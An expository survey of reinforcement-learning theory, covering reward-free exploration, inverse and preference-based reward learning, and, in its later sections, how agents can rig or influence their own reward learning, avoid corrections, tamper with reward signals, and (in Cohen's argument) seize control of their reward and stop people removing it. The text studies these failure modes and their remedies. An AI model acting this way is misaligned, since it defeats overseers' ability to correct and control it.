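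## How to explore the environment first and settle the reward later

Developers often change a reward function many times because the first versions produce behaviour they didn't intend. Collecting new data for every version is wasteful. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases to avoid this. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for several episodes without seeing any reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy using only the data it collected. Anyone may supply the reward function, including an adversary who has seen the data.

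The environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than H in an episode. The agent succeeds if its policy's value is within ε of the best. T is again the transition function.

### How the agent reaches rarely visited states

A bandit agent can try any arm at any time, but a robot has to get to a room before it can learn what happens there. Wandering at random may take exponentially long to reach a distant corner. Jin and colleagues instead give the agent a series of invented goals:

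1. For one state s and one step h, the reward is 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then finds policies that reach s at that step as often as possible.
2. On arrival, the agent picks an action at random, so that over time it tries all of them.
3. The agent repeats this for every state and step, and keeps all the policies it has learned.
4. It runs policies drawn at random from this collection and records every transition.
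5. It estimates each transition probability as the share of its tries of an action in a state that led to a given next state.

Some states are almost impossible to reach, whatever the agent does. Jin and colleagues call a state significant if some policy reaches it with probability at least ε/(2SH²), and their analysis ignores the others. With 10 states (S), 10 steps (H) and ε = 0.2, this threshold is 1 in 10,000. At each step, at most S states fall below it, and a wrong estimate for one of them changes the total reward by at most H when the agent reaches it. Ignoring them all therefore changes a policy's estimated value by at most ε/2. This calculation assumes that rewards stay between 0 and 1, so the agent can't safely ignore a rare state that is a catastrophe a million times worse than an ordinary loss.

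The estimated T may be badly wrong in states the agent rarely reaches, so the simulation lemma gives no useful bound. Jin and colleagues instead weight errors by how often a policy can encounter them. They prove that, with high probability, the value calculated from the estimated T is within ε of the true value for every policy and every reward function at once.

The same model works for any later reward function because it estimates every policy's value to within ε. It underestimates the best policy by at most ε. The planner picks a policy whose estimated value is within ε of the highest estimate, and the model overestimates that policy by at most ε. The chosen policy's true value is therefore within 3ε of the best, and the agent needs no new data when the reward function changes.

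### What it costs not to know the reward function

An agent that knows the reward function from the start needs a number of episodes proportional to SA, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Preparing for any possible reward function raises this to S²A. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 400 instead of 40. Current bounds multiply both numbers by H³/ε², where H is the number of steps per episode and ε is the allowed error. For 10 steps and ε = 0.2, this factor is 25,000, so the agent needs about 1 million episodes for one given reward function and 10 million for all of them, ignoring constants and logarithms.

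The extra factor of S arises because estimation errors no longer cancel when the reward is chosen after exploration. Suppose an action leads to each of S next states with about equal probability, and the agent has tried it n times. Its estimate of each probability is typically off by about 1/√(Sn). If the reward function is fixed in advance, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and the expected reward is off by about 1/√n. But an adversary who sees the estimates can assign a reward of 1 to every overestimated state and 0 to the rest. The errors then add up to about √(S/n), so the agent needs S times as many tries for the same accuracy. Jin and colleagues prove their lower bound with an environment where a branching path ends in many such actions, and the rewards can be set to send the agent to any one of them.

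Their algorithm needs about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes, and later algorithms reduced H⁵ to H³. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that H³ is the best possible when T may differ from one step to the next. So for small environments of this kind, researchers now know how many episodes reward-free exploration needs, up to logarithmic factors.

The agent needs even fewer episodes if only a limited number of reward functions matter and they are chosen without looking at the data. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that about SAH³/ε² episodes are then enough for all of them together, as few as for a single reward function known in advance. However, this holds only for very small ε, because their bound has a second term of S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε. In the example with 10 states,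 that term is about 13 trillion episodes. Ridel and Cohen reduce it to S²AH⁴/ε, or 20 million. This is still more than the 10 million episodes that prepare the agent for every reward function. Their total is smaller than the total for that approach only when ε is below about 0.09.

### Why exploration has to proceed in stages

Agents exploring without a reward function can collect their data in several phases. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (Barnea, Levy and Mansour, 2026) considers many agents that explore copies of the same environment in parallel. In each phase, every agent runs one episode with a policy fixed beforehand. The agents share what they have seen only when the phase ends.

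The lower bound uses an environment that works like a combination lock. At each step, one of the A actions keeps the agent in the good state, and every other action sends it to a sink, where it stays until the episode ends. The agents don't know the combination, so if m agents start, on average only m/A of them are still in the good state after the first step, m/A² after the second, and so on. With 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, so if a million agents ran in a single phase, about one would stay in the good state to the end.

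With ten phases, four robots are enough for this lock. In the first phase, each tries a different first action. In the second, all four use the action that worked, and each tries a different second action. They continue this way and open the lock after 40 episodes. If they had only five phases, they would have to guess two actions at a time, which takes 16 robots per phase. Barnea and colleagues prove that, in general, when an algorithm has fewer phases than steps, the number of agents it needs grows exponentially with the ratio of steps to phases.

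They also give an algorithm that learns any environment of this type in H phases, one for each step of the episode. It needs about S⁶H⁶A/ε² agents, which is polynomial but comes to 100 trillion for the small example. They leave open whether parallel exploration needs that many. In practice, the lower bound means that a developer who collects one large batch of data with a fixed policy, and only then starts learning, may have no record of what lies behind the lock, however large the batch is.

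### Inferring a reward function without knowing T

Reward-free exploration doesn't specify where the reward function comes from. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers it from an expert's behaviour, and most methods assume that the learner knows T. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues give their learner everything about the environment except the reward. The learner then chooses the states from which an expert demonstrates. One of their test grids contains a "jail" that an agent can't leave. All actions are equally good there, so the expert acts at random. An older method requests demonstrations wherever the expert's actions are hardest to predict, so it can keep requesting them from the jail forever and learn nothing. This wastes demonstrations, but the learner itself is never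 trapped.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent already knows its environment. In its example, four paths lead to different objects, and an expert recommends one path. The robot knows neither how hard each path is nor what each object is worth. The expert may prefer the treasure to the carrot and still recommend the path to the carrot, because the treasure is nearly impossible to reach. A robot that only collects recommendations can't distinguish this from a preference for the carrot, so it has to walk the paths to learn how hard they are.

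Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so Lindner and colleagues work with the whole set that makes the expert's policy optimal. They compare the true set with the set the robot would compute from its estimates. For every reward function in the true set, the other contains one that differs from it, at each state and action, by at most the sum of two parts:

- the error in the estimated probability that the expert takes the action, multiplied by what the expert would lose by taking it;
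- the errors in the estimated probabilities of the next states, each multiplied by the value of that state, and added up.

Suppose an action would lower the expert's return by 3, and the robot's estimate of how often the expert takes it is off by 0.1. The first part is then 0.3. If the next states are worth up to 8 and the L1 error in T is 0.05, the second part is at most 0.4. Asking the expert again reduces only the first part, and trying the action again reduces only the second. The result guarantees that a good candidate exists but not that the robot will choose it, so it is compatible with the theorems on a misspecified T.

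Earlier work had used this split with a simulator that the learner can query about any state. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, AceIRL, has to travel instead. During each episode it sees where its actions lead and what the expert would do in the states it passes through. It then repeats the following steps:

1. For each state, action and step, it calculates how uncertain the reward still is. This uncertainty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits.
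2. It uses the current estimate of T to predict how much uncertainty would remain after the next batch of episodes under different exploration policies.
3. It counts only uncertainty that affects policies that could still be optimal, and picks the exploration policy that leaves the least.
4. It stops when the remaining uncertainty can't change the value of the resulting policy by more than the target.

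A simpler "greedy" version treats the current uncertainty as a reward and explores to maximize it. On the four-path problem, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to bring its regret below 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the best policy and 1 the worst. Random exploration needed 17,800, and the greedy version did worse still, at 24,200. Sampling uniformly from a simulator needed only 1,900. On three smaller test problems, AceIRL had little or no advantage over random exploration.

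In theory, AceIRL matches the worst-case rate achieved with a simulator, H⁵SA/ε², for rewards of at most 1. The single factor of S looks optimistic, because the second part of the error adds up mistakes over all next states. That sum typically shrinks as √(S/n), while AceIRL's confidence intervals shrink as 1/√n. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives a bound for a related online problem that grows with S²A, like the one for reward-free exploration, so it is safer to plan for S²A than for SA.

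Lazzati and colleagues' approach also shows that the two phases suit inverse reinforcement learning well. The learner first estimates T and collects the expert's behaviour. Then, for each candidate reward function, it calculates the gap between the best possible value and the value the expert achieves. Suppose an expert eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. A reward function that gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has a gap of 0.01. One that gives 1 for the cake and 0 for everything else has a gap of 1. Neither makes the muffin optimal, so the set of exactly fitting functions excludes both, although the first is nearly right. Measuring the gap also avoids the need to consult the expert about practically every state, which Lazzati and colleagues prove is necessary to learn the exact set in large environments.

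### Comparing behaviours that the agent can reach

A person who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to say which of two attempts was better. Preference-based reinforcement learning infers the reward function from such comparisons, and language-model developers use a version of it. If the transition function T is unknown, the agent's exploration limits which attempts it can show the human for comparison. For example, a robot that has never found the workshop can't show anyone a run in which it fetches a parcel from there.

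Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as speed or distance to a goal, and that the agent has to learn the weights. The probability that the human prefers one run to another depends on the difference in total reward, through the same S-shaped curve as in the Boltzmann model. Finding the two policies whose comparison would be most informative is computationally intractable even in small environments.

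They use randomness instead. In each round, the agent estimates the weights from all past answers, then draws random weights around that estimate. The draw varies most in the directions where the answers give the least information. The agent finds a near-optimal policy for the drawn weights, runs it, and asks the human to compare the result with a run of the previous policy. This method resembles Thompson sampling, which never asked a question in the lunch problem. It works here because the agent asks for a comparison in every round, in addition to running the policies, so asking doesn't take the place of a rewarding action. Regret after N rounds is on the order of √(κd³N), up to logarithmic factors.

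The constant κ is large when some comparisons are too easy. If two runs can differ by 10 in total reward, the human almost always gives the same answer, which carries little information about the exact difference. In that case κ is about 22,000, which multiplies the regret bound by about 150.

A second version saves the human's time. The agent collects a batch of paired runs without asking anything, then selects the pairs that would add most to its knowledge of the weights, and the human can answer them all at once. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, using the simulator's own reward in place of a human judge. The version with selected questions performed best and asked far fewer questions, though all versions came close to an agent that knew the true reward. In the worst case, however, no method can achieve regret of order √N without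 asking a number of questions proportional to N.

The guarantee doesn't count the steps an agent needs to learn T. It assumes a subroutine that returns a near-optimal policy for any weights the agent draws, and all the learning of T happens inside that subroutine. The theorem would be the same if the agent already knew T and used a planner there. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that a reward-free algorithm could serve as the subroutine, so that the agent explores once and afterwards only plans. The policy-optimisation methods people use in practice aren't reward-free and often need a lot of new experience for each reward function.

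### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Watching an expert in several environments narrows down the possible reward functions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies which environments to use when demonstrations are expensive. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change the weight of an object or the friction of a table, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

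The learner first warms up by going through the available environments in turn. It then estimates the reward function and looks for the environment where a mistake in the estimate would matter most, giving extra weight to kinds of mistake that the demonstrations so far couldn't reveal. It requests the next demonstration there, updates the estimate and repeats. Choosing an environment this way requires planning in each candidate, so the learner must know each environment's T or be able to simulate it, and only the reward is really unknown.

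Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the learner's loss in the worst of the available environments shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available. For an environment outside the set, there is a second term, which covers aspects of the reward that can't be learned from any of the available environments. Only a more varied set of environments reduces this term, however many demonstrations the learner sees. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are.

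They tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner had 10 environments to choose from and saw 100 demonstrations. They then measured its worst loss over 1,000 environments it had never seen, here multiplied by 100:

| How the learner got its demonstrations | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.9 | 13.6 |
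| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One fixed environment, inferring a reward | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| One fixed environment, copying the expert | 15.1 | 20.0 |

In the evenly varied set, nearly all the benefit came from using more than one environment, and choosing among them added little. Choosing mattered when some environments were redundant and others unusual, where it roughly halved the loss compared with a single fixed environment. The last two rows show that a reward function inferred in one environment did worse than plain copying, even though researchers often justify inferring a reward function by saying that it transfers better than copied behaviour.

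In a second test with 100 small mazes, active choice without a warm-up reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as taking turns did after 100. The active method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all worth the same. The warm-up, which the proof requires, made results slightly worse in these experiments, so the theory is probably stricter than necessary on this point. All the experts were simulated.

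### When exploring first is the better choice

Exploring first is worthwhile when the agent will serve many reward functions. In the example with 10 states, learning separately for each reward function takes 40 units of data and preparing for all of them takes 400, so exploring first uses less data once there are at least eleven. If the developer can list the candidate reward functions in advance and needs high accuracy, Li and colleagues' result makes exploring first worthwhile with as few as two.

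Exploring first also makes sense when human time costs much more than the agent's, because an agent with a good model of its environment can skip questions about the reward whose answers wouldn't change its decisions.

For a single reward function, learning the environment and the reward together usually needs less data. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound that Qi and colleagues proved for learning T and preferences together implies an average loss per episode of at most 0.2 after about 100 million episodes. Reward-free exploration needs about a billion to guarantee the same accuracy. The comparison is rough, because their bound averages over a prior and both figures leave out constants. But in general, an agent that knows something about what people want can leave most of the environment unexplored, which explains the gap. AceIRL benefited from this by ignoring policies that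 could no longer be optimal, although its better planning of each batch also helped.

An agent that explores first also earns reward only by accident until it has finished, as in the explore-then-exploit bandits.

### Restarts and free mistakes

Nearly all these guarantees are stated in numbers of episodes, and the agent restarts after each episode. Jin and colleagues' illustration has states that the agent can't leave, and so does the lock, with its sink. These do no harm because the next episode begins back at the start. In a continuing task without restarts, the agent would need a communicating environment, where it can always find its way back.

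The guarantees also don't account for harm done during exploration. They limit how many episodes the agent needs, but not what happens during them. This matters more here than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the algorithm deliberately learns to reach every state it can. If a robot can fall down the stairs and break, it will practise reaching that state as reliably as possible, then go back to try every action there. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that active exploration may be impossible where safety is critical, and mention damage to a helicopter and harm to people around a self-driving car. They offer a version that learns from existing records, but it can evaluate a reward function only as far as those records cover the environment.

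Without restarts, a robot would get only one attempt at the ten-step lock, with about one chance in a million of getting through. After its first wrong action, it would learn nothing more about the combination.

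## How to check that the agent cannot steer what it learns about its reward

An agent that asks people what they want can influence their answers. The methods in the last two sections treat each answer as evidence about preferences that the agent's actions don't change, and the corrupted-reward model leaves out agents that influence what they learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it. Such an agent has a reason to seek whichever answer would give it an easier task.

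### Two conditions on a learning process

A history h is the complete sequence of the agent's actions and observations. Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process, ρ, as a rule that gives every candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) for every history. They assume the agent knows this rule. The agent needn't know its environment μ, which includes how people will answer each question, but it has a prior over possible environments.

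A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. Formally, there must be a second rule, η, that gives each reward function a probability in each environment, such that for every history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σμ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h).

What the agent does and sees then matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

A learning process is unriggable if, from any point in a history, the expected reward function is the same under every policy π, and riggable otherwise. The expected reward function is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. If two candidates are equally likely, for example, it scores every history midway between their two scores.

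Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the agent has reached a partial history g. Under policy π, the probability it expects R to have at the end is Σh P(h | g, π) × P(R | h, ρ).
2. Replace P(R | h, ρ) by the sum over environments in the definition above.
3. For each environment, the policy now appears only in Σh P(h | g, π) × P(μ | h), which is the agent's expected later belief in μ. A Bayesian agent can't expect its own belief to rise or fall, so this equals its present belief, P(μ | g).
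4. What remains is Σμ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | g). It doesn't contain π, so no policy can change it.

### A child who asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both conditions with a child who is choosing between two careers. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever reward function that parent recommends. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so a child who ends up with the banker's reward function scores 10 and one who ends up with the doctor's scores 1. The learning process never changes, but the child may have any of three priors about the parents:

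| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on which career is a toss-up | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| Their answers are independent | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

If the parents are certain to agree, the right career is a fact about the world, and either parent can reveal it. If their answers are independent, the child can't expect to do better by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is unriggable, but no rule η fits it. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of the banker's reward function while still thinking this world possible, so η must give that function probability 1 in this world.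 A child who hears "doctor" from the father also still thinks this world possible but becomes certain of the doctor's reward function, so η must give the banker's function probability 0 in the same world.

Under the third prior, the child simply picks a career by picking a parent.

The process in the middle case is unriggable only if both parents are equally likely to say "banker". If the child puts the chances at 51 per cent for the mother and 49 per cent for the father, asking her is worth 5.59 and asking him 5.41, so the child has a reason to prefer her. Even at equal odds, the child can steer the result if the parents' answers are independent and the child can read the mother's diary before asking anyone. If she would say "banker", the child asks her. If she would say "doctor", the child asks the father, who may still say "banker". The chance of ending up a banker rises from 1/2 to 3/4,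 and the expected score from 5.5 to 7.75. Armstrong argues in a later post, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, that such processes are unstable and usually stop being unriggable once the agent can gain extra information.

### What a known environment does to learning

In the third case, the child knows its environment, so it is choosing an answer rather than learning one. If an agent can influence its own learning process, becoming more certain about the world may therefore make it worse at learning what people want.

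If the learning process is uninfluenceable and the agent already knows its environment, the agent can't learn anything about its reward function, even if it is unsure what that function is. The sum in the definition then has only one term, so every history gives the same probabilities for the reward functions.

So when an alignment result assumes a known environment but the robot still learns from a human, "known" must have a narrower meaning. In the assistance game, for example, "known" applies only to the transition function T. The robot still has a prior over several environments that share T but differ in what the human does.

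A designer can also use the assumption as a test, by supposing for each possible environment that the agent knows it is in that one. If the agent could still reach different reward functions by acting differently in any of them, the learning process is influenceable. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, describes uninfluenceability, the stronger condition, as being "unriggable in all background info about the universe". In the parents example, the process passes the test in the two worlds where the parents agree but fails in the world where they disagree.

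### Reversed learning

An unriggable process can still allow serious manipulation. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function normally rewards a win by its own colour. Before the toss, the agent can press a button that swaps the two reward functions but not the colours. Each reward function has probability 1/2 whether or not the agent presses the button, so the average reward function stays the same and the process is unriggable. But pressing the button means the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. If the agent wins 60 per cent of its games when it tries and can always lose on purpose, pressing the button raises its expected reward from 0.6 to 1.

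Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, Theorem 4, which shows how to construct an uninfluenceable process from any unriggable one by using a larger set of environments. Under the new process, the agent makes the same predictions and each history leads to the same expected reward function, so the same behaviour is optimal.

For the child with independent parents, the construction gives these reward functions:

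- if both parents would say "banker", 3/2 of the banker's function minus 1/2 of the doctor's;
- if both would say "doctor", 3/2 of the doctor's minus 1/2 of the banker's;
- if they would disagree, half of each.

After the mother says "banker", the child thinks the father would be equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the first and third functions equals the banker's reward function, as the original process requires. But in the world where both parents recommend banking, the child's reward function now penalizes success as a doctor, though neither parent said it should.

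The theorem is less reassuring than it may seem because it preserves optimal behaviour. The chess agent still presses the button and loses on purpose, even after its learning process has become formally uninfluenceable. A designer has to check both that some rule η exists and that it gives the right reward function in each environment.

Armstrong and colleagues note a further loophole. Any learning process can be rewritten as one fixed reward function that gives each history its average score under the reward functions the process would have assigned to it. The child who picks a parent then has a fixed reward function that gives 10 for hearing "banker". A fixed function is trivially uninfluenceable, so the child passes the check while behaving exactly as before. The check works only on a description that keeps the candidate reward functions separate.

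### Giving up reward to get an easier goal

With a riggable learning process, an agent may choose a policy that is worse than another by every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child asks the mother, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9 by the banker's function, while asking the father gives 1 by the doctor's. Yet asking the father scores higher under both functions, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker's and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's.

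Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never gives up reward with certainty in this way. For every riggable process, replacing the original reward functions with certain others, while leaving the rule otherwise unchanged, makes the best policy do so. A designer who tests a riggable process and doesn't see this behaviour may just have been lucky with the reward functions.

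### Counterfactual reward learning

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write one itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise what someone would have written there if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because its note is no evidence about what the other person would have written.

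To apply this, the designer fixes a default policy. For each possible environment, the designer then works out which histories that policy would produce and which reward functions the original process would assign to them. The resulting probabilities define η, which depends on the environment and the default policy but not on what the agent actually does.

They compared ordinary and counterfactual agents in a grid of 4 by 3 squares. From the starting square, money is one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 by the banker's function and the stethoscope 1 by the doctor's, and each step costs 0.1. An agent that has asked nobody gives each function probability 1/2. The default policy goes straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent aims for whatever she would say. The researchers trained the agents with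 Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, in 1,000 runs for each set-up. The agents learned to behave as follows, where "true reward" takes the mother's answer as correct:

| Prior about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Reward by its own count | True reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
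| Both say "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, career unknown | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent knows what the mother will say but has to walk over and hear her answer before it counts. In the second, it knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids asking, because a 50% chance at the banker's reward is worth more to it than a certain doctor's reward.

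The agent refuses to ask because the rule keeps its probabilities at 50:50 if it asks nobody. If the parents always agree and the chance of "banker" is p, asking the father is worth 0.7 + 9p and taking the money at once is worth 4.9, so the agent avoids the question whenever p is below about 0.47. A designer can prevent this by making the default probabilities match the answers the agent expects.

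The experiment confirms the calculations but is not independent evidence that the counterfactual method finds the right goal. The mother's answer is correct here only because the default policy goes to her. If the father's answer had counted as correct instead, the ordinary agent in the third row would have earned the full 5.2.

A counterfactual agent can still learn from the father's answer, but only as evidence of what the mother would say. If the two agree with probability q, asking him first and following his advice is worth 5.5q − 0.3, while asking her is worth 5.0. The agent therefore asks him only if q is above about 0.96.

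### What the counterfactual agent has to know

The remedy requires the agent to predict what would have happened under a policy it isn't following. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that, for the agent to learn to do this, the causes that shape people's feedback must be stable and learnable, and must work the same way whether or not the agent follows the default policy. An agent that is still learning its environment will get some of these predictions wrong.

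A counterfactual agent also has to give up some information. It could learn more about its goal by continuing to follow the default policy, but once it starts to act usefully, it permanently loses the chance to observe some of what that policy would have revealed. And it may ignore a real correction. If a person changes the reward function because the agent has just broken something, the agent may reason that she wouldn't have made the change under the default policy.

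Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process which humans can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to rule out rigging must therefore decide many things before the agent runs, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is a serious drawback, because people often discover what is wrong with a reward function only after they see the agent act on it.

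### What causal diagrams can rule out

Everitt and colleagues analyse the same problem, which they call feedback tampering, with causal influence diagrams. In these graphs, arrows run from causes to effects, and special nodes represent the agent's decisions and rewards. An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Even then, the agent may have no such incentive, because the effect along the path could be zero.

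The running example is a grid in which the agent should bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. Its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can get the function corrected by visiting the user, or change the reward settings itself by standing on certain squares. An ordinary agent sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects both.

An agent can instead judge its plans by its present reward function. If it foresees that a correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though it would keep its present function permanently has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, so in the example it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. However, it doesn't prepare for corrections, so it may spend time moving rocks into the goal area and later have to remove them.

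Another alternative, direct learning, treats the human's feedback as data about a fixed but unknown reward function. The assistance game is an example. Everitt and colleagues show that a direct learner's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative about what the human wants. Their result assumes that the feedback doesn't itself change the state of the world, that the human's preferences carry no information about how the world works, and that the reward doesn't depend on the feedback.

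They leave uncertainty about T out of most of their diagrams for simplicity. In a footnote, they say that adding it requires further assumptions, including that the feedback doesn't depend on T. That assumption will often fail. For example, a person's choice between using the courier and delivering a parcel herself depends on the courier's odds, so the robot can learn about the environment from her behaviour, as well as about her. The robot may then have a reason to provoke reactions from her just to find out how the environment works.

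Even when the assumptions hold, the agent may seek information in ways people dislike. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. A direct learner also needs a correct model of how feedback depends on preferences. The designer has to supply this model, because the learner never observes the true rewards and so can't learn the model from data. If the model relies on a slightly wrong T, the learner can infer a badly wrong reward function without any manipulation. If the model makes a valid correction look uninformative, the learner will ignore the correction.

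Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn in an uninfluenceable way but plan as though nobody would ever change its learning process. It would then have no reason to resist such a change, so people could switch the process off if it went wrong. This restores some of the control that people lose with a fully uninfluenceable process.

### Testing where the reward comes from

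An ordinary reinforcement learner with the fixed goal "maximise the total reward I observe" passes both of Armstrong and colleagues' checks, because it has only one candidate reward function. It may still interfere with the device that sends the reward. Everitt and Hutter call this the wireheading problem in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They propose that the agent treat the reward signal as evidence about a utility function, and they constrain its actions to remove the incentive to tamper with the signal.

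Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent's incentive to intervene in its reward comes from uncertainty about the environment. Suppose a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may be the number on the box or the number in front of the camera.

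The agent can test these explanations by holding up a sheet of paper with a 1 on it. Suppose it normally earns 0.4 per step and gives the camera explanation a probability of 0.1. During the test, it earns 1 if that explanation is right and 0 if it isn't, so on average it loses 0.3 compared with a normal step. If the explanation is right, it can earn an extra 0.6 on every later step. With 1,000 steps left, this adds 60 on average, so the test is worthwhile. With four steps left, it adds only 0.24, which is less than the 0.3 lost during the test, so the agent does better to keep working.

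The test confirms the camera explanation, because the camera does send whatever is in front of it. No observation could show the agent that its designers meant the number on the box. After the test, the agent does best by keeping the paper in place and stopping anyone from removing it.

In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen sets out the argument's six assumptions:

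1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning and to act rationally on them.
3. It is not likely to have a strong initial bias against the explanation that reward comes from the physical signal.
4. A test between the two explanations costs little, according to both of them.
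5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to run the test. The last two are meant to show that it can then take control of its reward and keep people from taking that control back. Cohen later noticed that the list omits the assumption that a test between the explanations is possible.

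A designer can try to make one of these assumptions false. An agent that has only ever seen chess boards may well have a strong bias towards "reward comes from winning", which violates the third. An agent that cares only about the near future may find the test not worthwhile, which violates the fourth. Confining the agent and its human operator in a sealed room for each task could violate the fifth by providing the missing theoretical argument.

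Giving the agent a correct model of where its reward comes from would also block the argument, because the agent would then have nothing to test. Cohen considers this unworkable because nobody can write down a good enough model of the real world. For the same reason, Cohen rejects Everitt and colleagues' remedy for tampering with reward inputs, which is to reward the agent according to its beliefs about the state of the world. Everitt and colleagues do allow for unknown environments, provided that observations sometimes reveal progress on the task. But the reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and in an unknown environment the agent forms those beliefs after the designers have finished their work.

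### Whether a trained agent aims at reward

The main objection to this argument is that a trained agent need not want reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, and may produce an agent that wants to win at chess or tidy a room instead. People are a common example, since most don't try to maximise the dopamine in their brains.

Cohen replies with a task that seems to require aiming at reward. An agent is repeatedly given a new video game and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to treat reward as evidence of success, work out what produces reward, and do it. Cohen argues that an agent that has learned this strategy for unfamiliar games would find that it works elsewhere too. As for people, they aren't pure reinforcement learners, because many of their drives are innate.

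This reply shows that a capable agent must be able to learn from reward, but not that it wants to get reward by whatever means it can. A player can use the score to work out the rules of a game and still have no wish to edit the file that stores the score. As long as nobody can edit the file, this player behaves the same as one who only wants a high number. The six assumptions don't settle which of the two training produces, which is an empirical question.

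*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave agents an internal signal of need that they could relieve on their own. In both tasks, the trained agents relieved the need and did not solve the task, although solving it would have earned more reward. A modest penalty for relieving the need made them work on the task again. Because the agents exploited their reward signal without maximising reward, the result is some evidence for the worry about tampering. It is weaker evidence for the picture of a rational agent that tests explanations of its reward and acts on what it finds.

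For agents that do fit that picture, counterfactual learning removes the reason to run the test. The default policy never interferes with the camera, so the rewards it would have produced can't be used to distinguish the two explanations. Cohen considers this approach potentially promising, but the agent stays permanently uncertain between the explanations and maximises a weighted average of both. In the box example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera, devote great resources to protecting it, and also try to raise the number on the box.

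## Why exploration fails when some mistakes cannot be undone

Suppose the two untried actions in Leike's minimal example of a trap are buttons, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

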